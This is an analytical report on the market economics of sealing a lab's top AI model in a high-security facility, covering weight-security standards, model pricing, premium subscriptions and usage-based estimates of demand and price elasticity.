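# Market demand and premium pricing for the single most capable AI model

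## The question, the products and how they are priced

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and without the developer's safeguards, so well-funded state hackers have a strong reason to try. One proposed defense is to keep a lab's strongest model in a single guarded facility, use it only there, and sell the public smaller models made from it. The lab would have fewer machines to defend, but it would no longer be selling its best product. Whether it could afford that depends on what customers are paying for.

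### The sealed facility

The research organisation RAND (2024) advised labs to gather every copy of their weights onto a small number of monitored systems. An attacker needs only one copy, so strong defences in one place achieve little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. At the highest of RAND's five security levels, Security Level 5 (SL5), a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, and the weights stay on a network with no link to the outside world "except for production use". This is a large exception, because production use means serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against attackers that capable.

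*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from several labs, gives a more detailed design. A lab designates the "covered models" that need this protection and puts every system that handles their weights inside a "Weight Enclave". The enclave occupies one physical facility, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave, which is meant to stop a file of several terabytes from getting out even if the other defences fail. The wider network around the enclave has no external connections either. Staff can train the model, study it and use it for research, but customers cannot reach it over the internet.

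So the lab needs something else to sell. Developers usually make a smaller model from a larger one by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. Labs routinely distil their own best models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Gemini Flash, a series that Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. This report calls any such product a derivative model.

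The technique for making derivative models is better established than the security benefit of selling only those models. RAND left distillation out of its recommended measures because it found little evidence that distillation works as a defence, though it allowed that the technique might turn out to be useful. Thiergart and colleagues count a covered model's outputs among the things to protect, since an adversary could train on them, and a derivative model is built from such outputs. Rivals can then train on the derivative model's own answers, a practice that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls adversarial distillation. A lab that sells only derivative models keeps the full weights in one place but still releases a weaker version of the original model's capabilities.

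For now, a lab that wants SL5 protection for its best model has to give up general sale. Brundage's 2025 essay, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues for something close to sealing a model while still selling it: the most capable weights would sit in a "deep vault", and approved kinds of query and response would pass through closely watched cables. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that could run trained models and that builders could start on with existing technology. But the sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they cannot yet serve millions of ordinary customers. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

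How much of a lab's revenue depends on selling its best model? Would rivals' releases force the lab to sell that model anyway?

Thiergart and colleagues give a reason to think the first problem will shrink. They expect that as labs approach fully automated AI research, a frontier model's value will come more from its work inside the lab than from serving customers. They may well be right, but the lab still has to pay for its chips in the meantime, and customers are one of the main sources of that money. Brundage is less encouraging on the second question. He wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, and that a security measure that slowed research or product development by half would be untenable.

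### The top model, the market leader and the dearest model

People use "the best model" loosely, which causes errors when discussing demand and pricing. A lab's top model is the most capable one it has, whether or not it is on sale. The market leader is the most capable model that customers can buy from any seller. The most expensive model is the one with the highest list price, and it may be neither of the other two.

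OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list illustrates the last point. Prices are per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship, costs $8 for input and $40 for output. The older GPT-6 Astra costs more, at $10 and $50, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for approved customers, costs $20 and $100. At Google, promotional credits cut the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to $2 and $10 until November 30, according to Google Cloud. This made it cheaper than Gemini 4 Neon, at $3 and $15, even though Carbon's standard price is higher.

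The gap between the top model and the market leader matters more, because it determines whether a lab can withhold its best model without losing much business. Suppose a lab has two models that score 90 and 80 on some agreed scale, and the best rival product scores 70. The lab can withhold the 90, sell the 80, and still have the best product on the market. If a rival then releases an 85, the lab is selling the second-best product and would have to release the 90 to win customers back.

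The benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page allow a rough test of how close any lab is to the comfortable position. Fable 5.2 is the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields. Claude Opus 5.5 is its second model, which buyers could move to if Fable 5.2 were no longer available. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
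|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |

Without Fable, Anthropic would still lead on the first two rows but would trail a rival on the other three. It already trails on business workflows, so whether it is the market leader depends on the job. These figures are Anthropic's own and leave out GPT-6.2 Astra, so if anything they overstate Opus 5.5's position.

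Restricting sales to approved customers is different from sealing a model. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists, at the same price as Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetting Mythos customers may reduce misuse, but it does not reduce the number of machines that hold the weights, because Anthropic also serves those weights to the general public as Fable.

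### How labs sell their models

Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription for limited use of several models. The top model often requires a more expensive plan. *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), by the cloud company Yotta Labs, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT's $100 and $200 plans and its business plans, with a cap on messages. *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a user guide by Claude Fast, reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic's Max plans covered Fable 5 for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, while subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits to use it.

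Companies buy seats for their employees, and these can also be split into standard and premium. A flat fee makes it hard to tell how much customers are paying for the top model, because someone who pays $200 a month may want the strongest model or higher limits on an ordinary one.

Software developers, and a growing number of large firms, pay by the token. Under its token-based enterprise agreements, OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input (text the model has recently processed and can reuse with little computation) and output. In September 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and $5 and $25 for Opus 5, a model one tier down. Ignoring caching, a job with 2 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens would cost $45 on Fable 5.1 ($20 for input and $25 for output) and $22.50 on Opus 5. Output makes up a fifth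 of the tokens in this example and more than half of the cost.

Few large customers pay exactly the list price. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* list, batch processing costs half the standard rate, so a buyer who could wait would have paid $22.50 for the $45 job, the same as the cheaper model costs in real time. Caching can matter nearly as much. If 1.5 million of the 2 million input tokens come from the cache, the job on Fable 5.2 costs $24.30 instead of $36, excluding the charge for storing the text in the cache. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Anthropic kept the base price unchanged when it released Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for cached text by 75%, a change that would not show up in a comparison of headline rates. The list price therefore differs from the effective price, which is what customers pay on average after discounts,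 caching and their choice of model.

Cloud companies also resell the models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace can negotiate a discount, which Anthropic applies before it reports the charge to Amazon, so they may pay less than the public list price. Resale complicates withholding a model because each channel needs machines that hold the weights, or a connection to machines that do, and because resellers publish schedules that customers plan around. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, AWS gives a launch date of September 8, 2026 and promises an end of life no sooner than a year later.

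The table gives list prices for early December 2026 from the labs' own pages, and the cost at each price of the same job, which uses 2 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. The lower Claude prices come from Anthropic's developer documentation, and the Grok price comes from xAI's *Pricing* page, last updated on October 10.

| Lab | Model on general sale | Input / output, per million tokens | Sample bill |
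|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $36.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $18.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $9.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $36.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $9.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4 / $20 | $18.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $13.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $6.75 |
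| xAI | Grok 4.7 (prompts under 200,000 tokens) | $2 / $6 | $7.00 |

The price drop from the top tier to the next varies considerably between labs. If a customer moves down one tier and uses the same number of tokens, Anthropic keeps half the revenue (Fable to Opus), OpenAI a quarter (Astra to Sol) and Google three-quarters (Carbon to Neon). On list prices alone, OpenAI would therefore lose the largest share of revenue per customer by withdrawing its flagship.

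### What the evidence can show

List prices are public and exact, but they don't measure how much customers buy, since a lab can put a high price on a model that hardly sells.

A model's spend share, its part of the money customers pay, is a closer measure of the revenue at stake than its token share, and the two shares can be very different. Suppose OpenAI sold only Astra and Sol, and Astra cost four times as much as Sol and handled a fifth of the tokens, with the same mix of input and output. Astra would then bring in half the revenue. The revenue at stake is what OpenAI would lose without Astra after counting the customers who move to Sol, so it depends on where they go as well as on Astra's spend share. OpenAI would lose three-eighths of its revenue if every Astra customer switched to Sol and used it just as much, and half if they all left for Anthropic.

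Researchers can survey buyers about why they chose a model and what would make them switch, but the answers don't commit buyers to spending anything. A manager who ticks "performance" as the main reason for a purchase may mean the strongest model available or one that is good enough for the firm's work. Those two meanings have opposite implications for a lab considering whether to withhold its best model.

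The most direct evidence comes from periods when customers could not buy a model they wanted. There were several in 2026, including one when Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5, which it later restored. Buyers' responses affected usage and revenue, which can be measured. But a short gap probably understates the cost of a permanent one. Replacing a model takes work and carries risk, so a customer who expects the old one back next month has good reason to wait. A sudden suspension can also overstate the cost, because the lab has no time to prepare a derivative model to sell instead.

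## Premium subscriptions and the highest-priced models of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT plan for $200 a month, ten times the price of its Plus plan. By March 2025 it was charging developers as much as $600 per million tokens for one model, and Anthropic, Google and xAI launched expensive plans later that year. People paid these prices, but their purchases don't clearly show strong demand for the best model, because most of these products sold extra computation or higher usage limits along with capability, and sometimes instead of it. GPT-4.5 came closest to being sold simply as a bigger, more knowledgeable model, and OpenAI stopped selling it to developers after four and a half months.

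### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model at the time, on February 27, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page lists the price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Fortune (2025) reported at launch that this was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, the company's standard model. The sample job from the previous section (2 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens) would have cost $225 on GPT-4.5 and $10 on GPT-4o. The same job costs $45 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

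For that money, buyers got a model that knew more and wrote better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that it correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and made up answers much less often. Human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the test, which is a real but modest preference, since 50% would mean no preference.

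GPT-4.5 was also not OpenAI's best model for every job. It was not a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, with an input price of $1.10, beat it by 87.3% to 36.7% on competition mathematics and by 61.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. GPT-4.5 won by 32.6% to 10.8% on SWE-Lancer, a different coding test. OpenAI seemed unsure how to describe the model. It first called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its technical paper, and according to Fortune it deleted the line within hours.

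OpenAI had warned on launch day that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the interface through which developers' software calls a model. On April 14 it announced that it would remove the model from the API on July 14. The main reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, was that the new GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost and with less delay. OpenAI's scores support this only in part. GPT-4.1 was far better at fixing bugs (54.6% against 38.0%), but GPT-4.5 stayed ahead on graduate-level science questions (69.5% against 66.3%) and on OpenAI's hardest instruction-following test (54.0% against 49.1%). GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which would bring the price of the sample job down from $225 to $8.

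The other reason was that OpenAI could use its resources elsewhere. A spokesperson said the company was phasing out GPT-4.5 to prioritize future models, Techzine reported. A developer on OpenAI's forum paraphrased product chief Kevin Weil as saying that the company needed its GPUs (the chips that run AI models) back. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the official statements.

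Some customers would have paid more. In a 2025 thread on the same forum, one developer suggested that OpenAI double the price of GPT-4.5, and others asked it to charge more instead of withdrawing the model. One wrote that GPT-4.5 was their only reason for paying for ChatGPT Pro and that they would probably cancel. But another was already hesitating over the cost, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had been giving away $75 worth of tokens a day in exchange for developers' data, so some of the use was free. People who post in a thread like this also probably care more about the model than most customers do.

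If there had been many such customers, OpenAI could have raised the price. It may not have done so partly because a very large model needs a minimum number of chips just to hold it in memory, however few people use it. A small group of enthusiasts may not be willing to pay enough to cover that cost.

OpenAI may also have had a security motive for the withdrawal, although it did not give one. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Mowshowitz (2025) thought the withdrawal reasonable while chips were short, and added that the customers still willing to pay might include rivals who wanted to distil the model's outputs. He quoted the essayist Gwern, who had long argued that labs could justify training expensive models they never meant to serve by distilling them into cheap ones. A sealed facility would have a very similar business model. But OpenAI did not seal GPT-4.5. It told VentureBeat, for *OpenAI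 moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025), that the model would remain in ChatGPT, which meant keeping the weights on machines that served the public. ChatGPT users lost it too on June 27, 2026, according to AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Dies June 27* (2026).

### o1-pro

OpenAI released o1-pro, its most expensive model of the period, in its API on March 19, 2025. OpenAI's *o1-pro* page lists the model at $150 for input and $600 for output, and describes it as a version of the reasoning model o1 that uses more computation to think harder. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI platform*, calculated that these prices were ten times those of o1 and a thousand times those of OpenAI's cheapest model.

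The main improvement of o1-pro over o1 was reliability. When OpenAI introduced the pro version in ChatGPT, OpenAI counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. By that measure, the pro version beat o1 in mathematics, coding and science. But it was slow, and developers could not display an answer while the model was still writing it.

The o1-pro model lasted much longer than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists o1-pro's shutdown date as October 23, 2026, nineteen months after its launch. Its successor, o3-pro, came out in June 2025 and is scheduled to leave the API on December 11, 2026. Microsoft (2025), which resold o3-pro, listed it at $20 and $80 per million input and output tokens, when ordinary o3 cost $2 and $8. The price of the pro version had fallen by 87% within three months of o1-pro's launch, but it was still ten times the price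 of ordinary o3.

| Model | On sale to developers | Input / output, per million tokens | Multiple of the ordinary model's price | Sample bill (ordinary model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27 to July 14, 2025 | $75 / $150 | 30 / 15 (GPT-4o) | $225 ($10) |
| o1-pro | March 19, 2025 to October 23, 2026 | $150 / $600 | 10 / 10 (o1) | $600 ($60) |
| o3-pro | June 2025 to December 11, 2026 | $20 / $80 | 10 / 10 (o3) | $80 ($8) |

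OpenAI no longer treats this kind of product as a separate model. It now recommends that customers leaving o3-pro use GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, with a "pro" setting switched on. Customers who bought o1-pro were paying for o1 to work longer, and a lab that withheld its best model could sell the same service on its second-best. The $600 price of o1-pro is therefore weak evidence that customers would pay heavily for a stronger underlying model.

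### The $200-and-up plans

ChatGPT Pro bundled several things that a buyer might want. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, the $200 plan included o1 pro mode and unlimited use of o1 (then the company's "smartest model"), two lesser models and voice conversation. OpenAI justified the plan by citing the amount of computation that advanced AI needs.

Early access became another benefit of the Pro subscription, partly by accident. Pro subscribers got GPT-4.5 on launch day, and Plus subscribers were to start getting it the following week. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had wanted to give it to both groups at once but was "out of GPUs".

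About a month after Pro went on sale, Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on it and that people used it "much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). He had chosen the price himself and thought the plan would make some money, according to TelecomTalk's *OpenAI Is Losing Money on ChatGPT Pro Plan, Says CEO* (2025).

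We can infer from Altman's remark that subscribers valued the plan at $200 or more, but not how many subscribers there were or what they would have paid for the model alone. The remark also isn't proof of huge demand for the best model, because a flat fee attracts the heaviest users, who pay nothing extra for each question. At o1-pro's later API price, $200 would buy about 333,000 output tokens. If a hard question used 10,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning, the fee would cover 33 questions a month. A researcher could easily ask that many in two days, but might not have asked them at $6 each.

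MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Pro at $20 a month, Max 5x at $100 and Max 20x at $200. The Max labels give each plan's usage allowance as a multiple of Pro's, so the $100 plan costs the same per unit of use as Pro, and the $200 plan costs half as much per unit. On these figures, Max subscribers paid for more usage, with no visible surcharge for capability. In summer 2026, Anthropic introduced a clearer surcharge by making Pro subscribers buy credits to use Claude Fable 5.

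The other two bundles were even broader. Google launched AI Ultra in May 2025 at $249.99 a month, with Deep Think (a slower, more thorough mode of Gemini), the Veo video generator, 30 terabytes of storage and a YouTube Premium subscription. xAI's SuperGrok Heavy followed in July at $300 a month, with early access to new features and to Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several copies of Grok 4 on a problem at once. As with o1-pro, much of what subscribers got was more computation.

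In April 2026, OpenAI added a $100 Pro plan. Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan* noted that it had the same advanced models as the $200 plan, but the $200 plan allowed four times as much use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Subscribers who still chose the $200 plan were therefore paying the extra $100 for more usage. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* page describes plans at $100, $200 and $500 in autumn 2026. The $500 plan has the largest allowance and is the only one with "Ultrafast" versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so its subscribers are paying for speed and more usage.

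Capability still matters to subscribers, since few people would pay $200 for unlimited use of a poor model. But counting every subscriber to an expensive plan as a buyer of the top model would overstate how much revenue depends on offering that model, perhaps by a lot.

### The Opus price cut

Until November 2025, Anthropic charged $15 for input and $75 for output on Claude Opus, its most capable line. It cut those prices to $5 and $25 when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost of the sample job from $67.50 to $22.50.

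After a price cut of two-thirds, customers would have to buy three times as many Opus tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them. If they bought only twice as many, that revenue would fall by a third. How much more they buy depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. Sales figures from before and after the cut should in principle reveal it.

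Any rise in Opus use after November combines the effects of a better model, a lower price and looser limits. Opus 4.5 was better than the model it replaced, so customers had a reason to use it more even at the old price. Anthropic also removed the special caps on Opus use in its subscriptions, and said that subscribers on its Max and premium team plans would now get about as many tokens for Opus as they previously had for Sonnet, the cheaper line.

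The looser limits are consistent with Anthropic having kept Opus expensive because it was short of chips. A lab in that position would be expected to lower the price and relax the caps together once it had a model that was cheaper to run. Competition could also explain the price cut, since OpenAI was already selling o3 for $2 and $8. Either way, Anthropic did not think that continuing to charge $75 for its best model was its best option. Fable has since replaced Opus as the most expensive Claude model on general sale.

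### Willingness to pay, or rationing?

A very high price may show that customers value the model highly and that the lab is charging as much as they will pay. Or the lab may have too few chips to serve everyone, and so sets the price high enough to deter most people. Both can be true, because even a price meant to limit demand only works as a price if some customers still pay it. The two explanations differ in how withdrawing the model would affect the lab's revenue.

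Suppose a lab's top model costs customers ten times as much per token as its second model and uses ten times as much chip time. If chips are scarce and customers are waiting for the second model, the lab can move the top model's chips to it, sell ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, and lose no revenue. The earlier estimates of lost revenue for OpenAI's Astra and Sol assumed that customers who switched to the second model would use the same number of tokens and that the freed chips would earn nothing. Those estimates are too high if the top model's price serves to ration scarce chips. If the price is mostly profit, or nobody wants the extra tokens from the second model, moving the chips will not make up the loss.

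The evidence suggests that OpenAI's high prices in early 2025 reflected both the rationing of scarce computing capacity and the cost of running the models. The company said that it was out of GPUs, staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 for that reason, and then withdrew the model to concentrate on others. With the sample job's mix of tokens, GPT-4.5 earned 28 times as much per token as GPT-4.1. Withdrawing it would still have made financial sense if it needed more than 28 times the chip time per token, or if its chips sat partly idle for lack of customers. The use of the same tenfold multiple for o1-pro and o3-pro also looks more like a charge for computation than a guess at what buyers would pay. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) also attributed o1-pro's price to the computing power it used.

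If a flat subscription fee doesn't discourage use, a lab has to ration it by imposing limits. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their Pro and Max allowances in other companies' agent software and charged separately for that use, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Users also suspected Anthropic of making Claude think less to save computation. Anthropic confirmed that it had changed the default level of reasoning in its coding tool but denied that a shortage was the cause, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. The same article noted that large enterprise customers had moved to paying entirely by the token, which makes heavy users pay for what they use.

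Some evidence still supports the willingness-to-pay reading. Some developers offered to pay more for GPT-4.5, and o1-pro stayed on sale for nineteen months. A lab would also need to turn people away only if many wanted the product. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the revenue came from those buyers, which could have been a tenth or a thousandth.

The labs have data that could settle much of this. The most useful figure would be each model's revenue per hour of chip time. If the top model earns far more per hour than the second, customers are paying for capability, and the lab would lose that margin by sealing the model. If the two earn about the same, the high price mostly covers computation. A price change on an existing model, with no new release and no change in limits, would measure elasticity more cleanly than the Opus cut did. It would also help to know how labs respond to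 getting more chips. A lab that had been rationing would cut prices or raise limits, while one charging as much as customers will pay could keep its price and leave some chips idle.

Subscriptions need a different test, because the fee is the same however much someone uses the model. A lab could offer two plans at $200, one with its best model and modest usage limits and the other with its second-best model and much higher limits, and see which people chose. OpenAI may already have rougher evidence in its records. When it removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026, it could have counted how many of the model's regular users cancelled Pro, how many moved to a cheaper plan, and how many kept paying $200 without it.

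## What usage studies measured about demand for new and better models

Labs don't publish revenue by model, so outsiders rely on other evidence of demand. Much of it comes from OpenRouter, a company that resells hundreds of models from nearly every developer and publishes how many tokens each one handles. By early 2026, people usually took its figures, along with surveys of business buyers, to show that businesses move to the newest strong model within weeks. If so, a lab that kept its best model off the market could expect to lose customers quickly. There is good evidence that businesses switch this fast, but much weaker evidence that they were switching to the strongest model or would have gone to a rival if they couldn't get it.

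Developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text, so the site's usage data is useful for studying buyers who can easily leave. The data excludes ChatGPT users and large companies with negotiated contracts, so it is poor evidence about other buyers. About half of the use is programming. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to both price and capability.

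### The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin collected daily token counts for 249 models between January 11 and April 11, 2025, and compared them before and after three launches. The clearest pattern followed Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Developers adopted it at once, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at the same time, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not visibly change.

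*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall in use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as nearly one-for-one with the rise of its successor. In February 2025 the older model had 47% of OpenRouter's tokens but 83% of the money spent on paid models. Although its price had not changed, it lost three-quarters of that revenue share within four weeks of the new model's launch, according to Zhang and colleagues, which would leave it with about 21%.

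New Claude models mostly replaced Anthropic's sales of older ones. They usually launched at about the same price, so customers who upgraded brought in little extra revenue unless they also used the model more. If Anthropic had kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet to itself, many of these customers might well have gone on paying for 3.5, at least for a while.

The other new models gained use without clearly taking it from existing ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most capable, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and use of those models did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did lead on benchmarks, also grew without an obvious loss to others, although developers could at first get only a free version with tight usage limits. In August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by free access in a popular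 coding app, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept growing. Fradkin and his co-authors concluded that some releases mainly enlarge the market. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where he presented the work, concluded more broadly that new models rarely take their users from other labs.

I would not put it that strongly, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Its daily volume rose from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. A model that handled a steady 5 billion tokens a day would have looked flat on a chart of tokens while its market share fell from 10% to 2%. Its lab would have kept all its existing users but lost potential business from new customers, or from old customers with new projects, who chose other models.

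### Who takes the business over a year

Zhang and colleagues followed market shares for much longer, tracking 358 paid model versions from 41 developers weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. They called a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it entered the market. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Its revenue in dollars fell much less because the market was growing. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median fall was 8%.

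A rival of similar strength launches almost every week, so it is hard to tell which model took the lost share by comparing usage before and after each launch. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which models gained share. They assumed that a model's own appeal stays constant once it is at least 26 weeks old, as long as its price doesn't change. Under that assumption, a fall in the combined share of these older models means that the alternatives have improved, and each newer model's gain shows how much it contributed to the improvement.

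By this method, newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move within one developer's range. The four-fifths figure is fairly stable for older-model age cutoffs from 12 to 45 weeks but drops to 53% at 52 weeks, where few models are old enough to count.

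These results are consistent with the Claude launch if customers first upgrade within a model family and new business goes to rivals over the following months. In that case, a lab that withholds its best model would have some time before it lost new business to rivals. How much time depends on the type of work. A frontier version lost half its share of programming tokens in nine weeks and half its share of role-play tokens in 29 weeks, but its share of translation tokens showed no measurable decline.

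Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer would lose about 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models altogether. A lab that kept its top model sealed would still release derivative models, so its loss would depend on how far behind they were. They also estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about 15, and that the frontier advances by roughly one standard deviation each year. A product three months behind where it could have been would therefore get about half the share at the same price. This is a rough figure for customers who can switch by editing one line of code, and I expect a bank with a tested system would be much slower to leave.

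### Using several models at once

A customer who already uses models from two labs can more easily leave one of them. Fradkin looked at four popular apps on OpenRouter and found that each used a mix of models. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. In the chat apps, SillyTavern's users favored DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc relied mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model.

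Each of an app's many users might still stick to one favorite model. Demirer and colleagues checked this using records of individual firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models still put more than 90% of their use through one of them, which suggests they were trying out alternatives more than dividing up the work. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm using several models there may have had only one supplier.

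### Why price and usage don't give an elasticity

*State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, is the largest of these studies, and it seemed to show that buyers barely care about price. It used records covering more than 100 trillion tokens to plot each model's average price against its total use, and the trendline was almost flat. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and the paper described demand as "relatively price-inelastic". Taken literally, this is a price elasticity of about -0.06, which means a lab could double its price and keep about 96% of its usage.

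The more expensive models are also better, so the trendline mixes the effect of quality with the effect of price. Customers in the same study paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude cost 13 times as much and had about one and a half times the use. Google would almost certainly not have increased Flash's sales by charging 13 times as much for it. Many people wanted Claude for coding and were willing to pay for it.

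A little algebra shows how badly the mixture can mislead. Let *e* be the true response to price, *b* the effect of quality on use, and *c* the amount by which quality rises with price:

log(use) = constant − *e* × log(price) + *b* × quality

The slope of a line fitted to price and use alone is then −*e* + *bc*. A slope of −0.06 could mean that *e* is 0.06 and quality has no effect, or equally that *e* is 1.1 and the effect of quality, *bc*, is 1.04, which nearly cancels it. Both cases produce the same trendline. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not formally analyze causes, but their conclusion that demand is inelastic requires such an analysis.

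To isolate the effect of price on demand, Demirer and colleagues studied open-source models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so several hosting companies often sell the same one at different prices. The researchers compared how many tokens each host processed per day, controlling for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepts.

Adjusting only for the date gives an estimate of -0.55, while comparing hosts of the same model gives -1.08. The study's preferred version also accounts for each host's usual popularity with a given model and for daily changes in demand for that model. It gives -1.11, with a wide margin of error, from about -0.7 to -1.5.

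This is a much better measurement, but it measures something slightly different. Demirer and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as Claude and Gemini because they cost nearly the same wherever they are sold. Changing hosts is also easier than giving up a model, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host itself, partly based on price. For these reasons, -1.11 is a doubtful guide to what customers would do if Anthropic raised the price of its best model.

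Zhang and colleagues included closed models and estimated a price elasticity of about -0.7 by comparing versions while adjusting for measured capability. They reasonably doubt this figure, because a seller facing it could raise its price by 10%, lose about 6% of its usage and earn 3% more while running fewer chips. It should therefore keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive. The expensive models probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make the estimate too close to zero. When they looked instead at how use changed after closed models' own price changes, they got about -0.9, again with a wide margin of error.

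| Study | What was compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, with no adjustment for quality | -0.05 to -0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of open-source models, adjusted for date | -0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-source model, preferred version | -1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | about -0.7 |
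| Zhang and colleagues | Closed models before and after a price change | about -0.9 |

The more careful estimates imply different results for Anthropic's two-thirds cut in the price of Opus. With an elasticity of -1.11, customers would buy 3.4 times as many tokens and Opus revenue would rise by 13%. With -0.7, they would buy 2.2 times as many and revenue would fall by 28%. The studies therefore don't establish whether a cut like that makes money, even before counting the cost of running the model.

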